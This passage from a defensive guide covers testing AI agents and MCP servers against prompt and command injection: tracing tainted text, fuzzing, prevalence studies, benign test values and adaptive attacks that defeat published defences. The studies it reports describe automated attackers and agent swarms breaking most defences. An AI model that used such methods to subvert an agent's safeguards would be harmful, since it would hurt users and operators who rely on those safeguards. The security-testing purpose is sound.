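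The remaining burden falls on the people who approve exceptions. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain policies, and that frequent questions wear them down. Willison expects people to click "OK" as fast as possible if an assistant asks about everything. The monitor should therefore decide routine calls by rule and ask only about rare actions that are hard to undo. When it asks, it should show the exact recipient, file or command, taken from the call itself and not from the model's explanation.

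## Testing the defences

Each defence protects particular boundaries, so a reviewer has to find every boundary before testing any of them.

### Tracing text from source to sink

For the code assistant, the review could go like this:

1. List every source of text that an outsider can influence. These include the issue and its comments, files in proposed code changes, and the descriptions and results of other people's tools. Any argument the model writes after reading such text belongs on the list too.
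2. Follow each value through the code to every place that interprets it. Continue past storage, because another program may use a saved title months later.
3. At each of these places, record which characters have special meaning and which defence handles them.
4. Search the code for calls that start programs, run queries or write to connections, and trace their values backwards. This can uncover rarely used paths, such as the `curl` fallback in the Figma server.

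The record for `pattern` might look like this:

| Boundary | What interprets the text | Defence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to model's input | Tokeniser | Separate encoding | Inspect the token numbers |
| Model's input to tool call | Model | Marked text, limited privileges | Adaptive attack |
| Client to server | Line splitter, JSON parser | JSON library, strict parsing | Round trip |
| Server to `grep` | Operating system, option parser | Argument vector, `--` | Search for known text |
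| Result to screen | Terminal | Visible control characters | Display an escape character |

An empty cell in the defence column is a finding in itself, even if nobody has worked out an attack.

### Data-flow analysis and guided fuzzing

Static data-flow analysis automates much of this tracing without running the program. The analyst specifies the sources, the sinks and the functions that neutralise text, and the software looks for paths from a source to a sink that skip those functions. It would report a search server that inserts `pattern` into a shell command. However, it can't establish whether anyone can trigger the flaw in practice, and it misses any sink the analyst didn't specify.

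Fuzzing runs the program with many inputs and watches for failures. Guided fuzzing uses the result of each run to choose the next input. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, combined both methods to examine MCP servers:

1. CodeQL, a tool for searching code, looked for paths from a tool's arguments to 367 functions that start programs, fetch web addresses or open files.
2. Further searches identified the tool that contained each path.
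3. A language model wrote requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a test value.
4. An agent ran the requests against a copy of the server, which recorded whether the value reached the dangerous function.
5. If the agent had chosen the wrong tool, the software reworded the request. If the value had not got far enough, it changed the value. Then it tried again.

A finding counted only if the dangerous function ran with the test value and had a visible effect. In 39,884 public repositories, Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when they wrote the paper. They also compared their software with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

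| Scanner | Method | False alarms | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Data-flow analysis and guided fuzzing | 0 of 130 | 10 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Agents that probe a running server | 56 of 130 | 83 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Checks of tool descriptions and settings | 32 of 130 | 95 of 130 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had already discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16% instead of 7.7%. It missed SQL and code injection because it checks only for command injection, unsafe file paths and requests to unintended addresses.

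In one case study, a Git tool inserted a file path into a shell command between double quotes. The model kept escaping the quotation marks in the test value before sending it, and the fuzzer needed eight rounds to confirm the flaw. A test that goes through the agent can therefore pass even though the server is vulnerable. Builders should also call the tool's handler directly, which is faster and prevents the model from changing the test value.

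*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) applies data-flow analysis both to the arguments a model passes to a tool and to the text the tool returns to the model. A reviewer who traces only the arguments would miss the returned text.

### Why prevalence figures differ

Published counts of vulnerable MCP servers are hard to compare because the studies used different sources. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers running on the public internet. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from public vulnerability records. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also started from public vulnerability records, but added security advisories and bug reports from 100 projects.

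| Study | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Three kinds of flaw, confirmed through an agent | 106 flaws |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | Flaws registered as GitHub security advisories | 68 flaws |
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 vulnerability records | Flaws in MCP servers, clients and SDKs | 24 flaws |
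| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 116 vulnerability records and 100 projects | Flaws in open-source MCP servers | 53 flaws in 45 servers |

Sun and colleagues found about one flaw per 376 repositories, while *Exposed by Design* reported about one per six servers. Tests of live servers can also reveal faulty access control and unsafe settings, which VIPER-MCP does not check for. Many of the repositories are probably small experiments that nobody runs. The 414 live servers came from a group of 640, and the rest might have given different results.

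Searching vulnerability records for "MCP" also returns many irrelevant entries, because the abbreviation has other meanings. Only 24 of the 119 records in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* were relevant. Sun and colleagues kept 63 of 146, after also excluding SDKs, clients and programming languages that their software doesn't support. Vulnerability records include only reported flaws and don't count safe servers, so they can't be used on their own to calculate the proportion of servers that are vulnerable.

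The definition of a vulnerability matters even more for prompt injection. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counts a tool as vulnerable if it has an unsafe data flow, even if no attack succeeds on any model. By that standard, a tool that fetches public issues would probably be vulnerable however carefully its developer wrote it. The paper's method found 94 of 95 confirmed cases from tool descriptions alone. Its false alarm rate is unknown, because a tool without a confirmed flaw may still have one.

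### Round-trip tests

For a parser, a test can specify exactly what should come out. In a round-trip test, the sender's code encodes a value, the receiver's code parses it, and the test checks that the value is unchanged. For messages, the test must also check how many arrive. If E encodes a message and P reads a stream, then for any valid messages a and b

P(E(a) + E(b)) = [a, b].

Sending a second message helps reveal a wrong length in the first. The test should use the real client's encoder and the real server's parser. If both ends use the same library, an encoding mistake can cancel out the matching decoding mistake.

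A small set of test values covers most of the sinks in the running example. None contains a harmful command, so a failed test causes only an error or a wrong result.

| Test value | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `can't parse date` | Single quotes in shells and queries |
| `say "hi"` | Double quotes in JSON and on Windows command lines |
| `a\b` | Backslashes in JSON, shells and some databases |
| `a;b` and `$total` | Separators and substitutions in a shell |
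| `-v` | Option parser |
| `100%` | Wildcards in `LIKE` queries, percent-encoding in addresses |
| `a` and `b` with a line feed between them | Message framing, headers and logs |
| `a` and `b` with a carriage return between them | Headers, server-sent events and terminals |
| `café` | Lengths counted in bytes |
| `{"debug": true}` | Libraries that parse strings as JSON without being asked |
| `=?base64?YQ==?=` | MCP headers whose plain value already looks encoded |
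| A role marker of the model in use | Tokeniser |

Where a field should reject a value, such as a line break in an email subject, the test should check that an error is returned and no email is sent. Testing with random strings that mix such characters can cover combinations nobody thought of.

For `-v`, an unchanged argument vector isn't enough, so the test has to check what `grep` does with the value:

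```python
def check_search(value):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory(dir=PROJECT) as folder:
        hit = Path(folder, "hit.txt")
        hit.write_text(value + "\n", encoding="utf-8")
        Path(folder, "miss.txt").write_text("unrelated\n")

        result = search_code(value, folder)
        assert result.stdout.decode("utf-8") == f"{hit}:{value}\n"
```

For the single-line values, the search should return only the one matching line. A value with a line feed needs a different expected result because `grep` searches for each of its lines separately. The tester should also temporarily remove `--` from the handler and confirm that the test for `-v` then fails.

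Round-trip tests don't cover messages that a correct encoder never writes, such as a tool call with two `folder` fields, an integer too large for some parsers, or an incorrect length. Testers have to write these messages by hand and check that the server rejects them.

### Why fixed attack lists mislead

Testing one value against a shell reveals a lot about how it will handle others, because a shell treats every unquoted semicolon the same way. This is less true of a language model, which may refuse one wording of an instruction and follow another.

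In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested ten defences, including delimiters, against five kinds of attack, which they offered as a minimum test for later defences. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, many developers have since relied on fixed lists of attacks, sometimes after using similar attacks to build the defence. A fixed list is still useful for checking whether an update has switched a defence off, but its results don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed by changing the wording after each failure.

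*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Ten of the defences were for prompt injection and two mainly for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In the main automated attack on agents, a language model proposed new attack texts, received scores for them and developed the most promising ones further. Four of the results were:

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
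|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Not stated separately | 71% |

PIGuard was the most resistant of four detectors, and attacks on the other three succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

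### How much the attacker can do

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker who has plenty of computing power and knows how the system works. One objection is that real attackers have fewer resources. In the tests of detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, whereas someone who hides a command in a bug report may never learn whether an agent followed it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives this objection some support. Attack strings developed on a small Qwen model succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who can't practise on the target model is therefore at a disadvantage. However, many agents use models that anyone can pay to use, so an attacker can often build a similar agent and practise in private.

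An attacker's knowledge of the defence seems to matter less. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Newer models resist better, but a stronger attacker can still break them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 agents search together for a working injection in each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see which attempts had come closest. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the target models held out in the following number of scenarios:

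| Target model | Unbroken after 150 attempts | Unbroken after up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacker tried to trigger an unrelated tool call, usually a harmless one, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless calls so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. Success rates for harmful actions might therefore be lower. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the Gemini models. In a separate test with those protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, within 25 attempts each.

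Policy checks need adaptive tests too, especially if a language model writes the policy. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) disguised the attacker's action as a necessary step so that Progent's policy model would permit it. On a small Qwen model, Progent lowered the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The disguise may have failed because it also made the instruction less forceful to the agent. The researchers work for a security vendor and tried only one handwritten attack, so this is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker.

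### What 100 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The approximate 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of up to about 3%. For n failed attempts, a good approximation is 3/n.

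Even a much lower rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A defence with this weakness would still pass the tester's 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Repeating one prompt adds little information if the model nearly always responds the same way. If the 100 attempts are ten prompts run ten times each, and each prompt always gives the same result, the test has only ten independent trials and the upper bound is about 26%.

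Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

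An average success rate can hide how many scenarios an attacker is able to break. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks*, two methods had almost the same average success rate against GPT-5, 4.5% and 4.7%, but one broke about 14% of the task pairs at least once in four attempts and the other broke 30%. A test report should therefore include the share of scenarios that an attacker broke at least once and the number of attempts allowed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares such rates only when the attackers had the same number of attempts.

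An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would predict. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacker in 35 of 100 scenarios when the attacker started without saved strategies and could not add any. It resisted in only 5 when the attacker could save successful strategies for later scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attacker that wrote directly to the model. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds before they failed, so a tester who stopped after 100 rounds would have recorded no successful attacks against them.

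The upper bound also applies only to the attacker used in the test. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash in all 100 scenarios, but attacks from a copy of itself succeeded in 13 of them with the same number of attempts.

### Reporting utility beside attack success

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so *AgentSecBench* (2026) measures how well an agent does its legitimate work as well as how often attacks succeed. A builder should run the same tasks with and without the defence, both under attack and not, and report all the results together, along with the number of tasks.

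When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, adding it to the agent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so it could not reduce the attacks' success rate, but it lowered the share of tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%.
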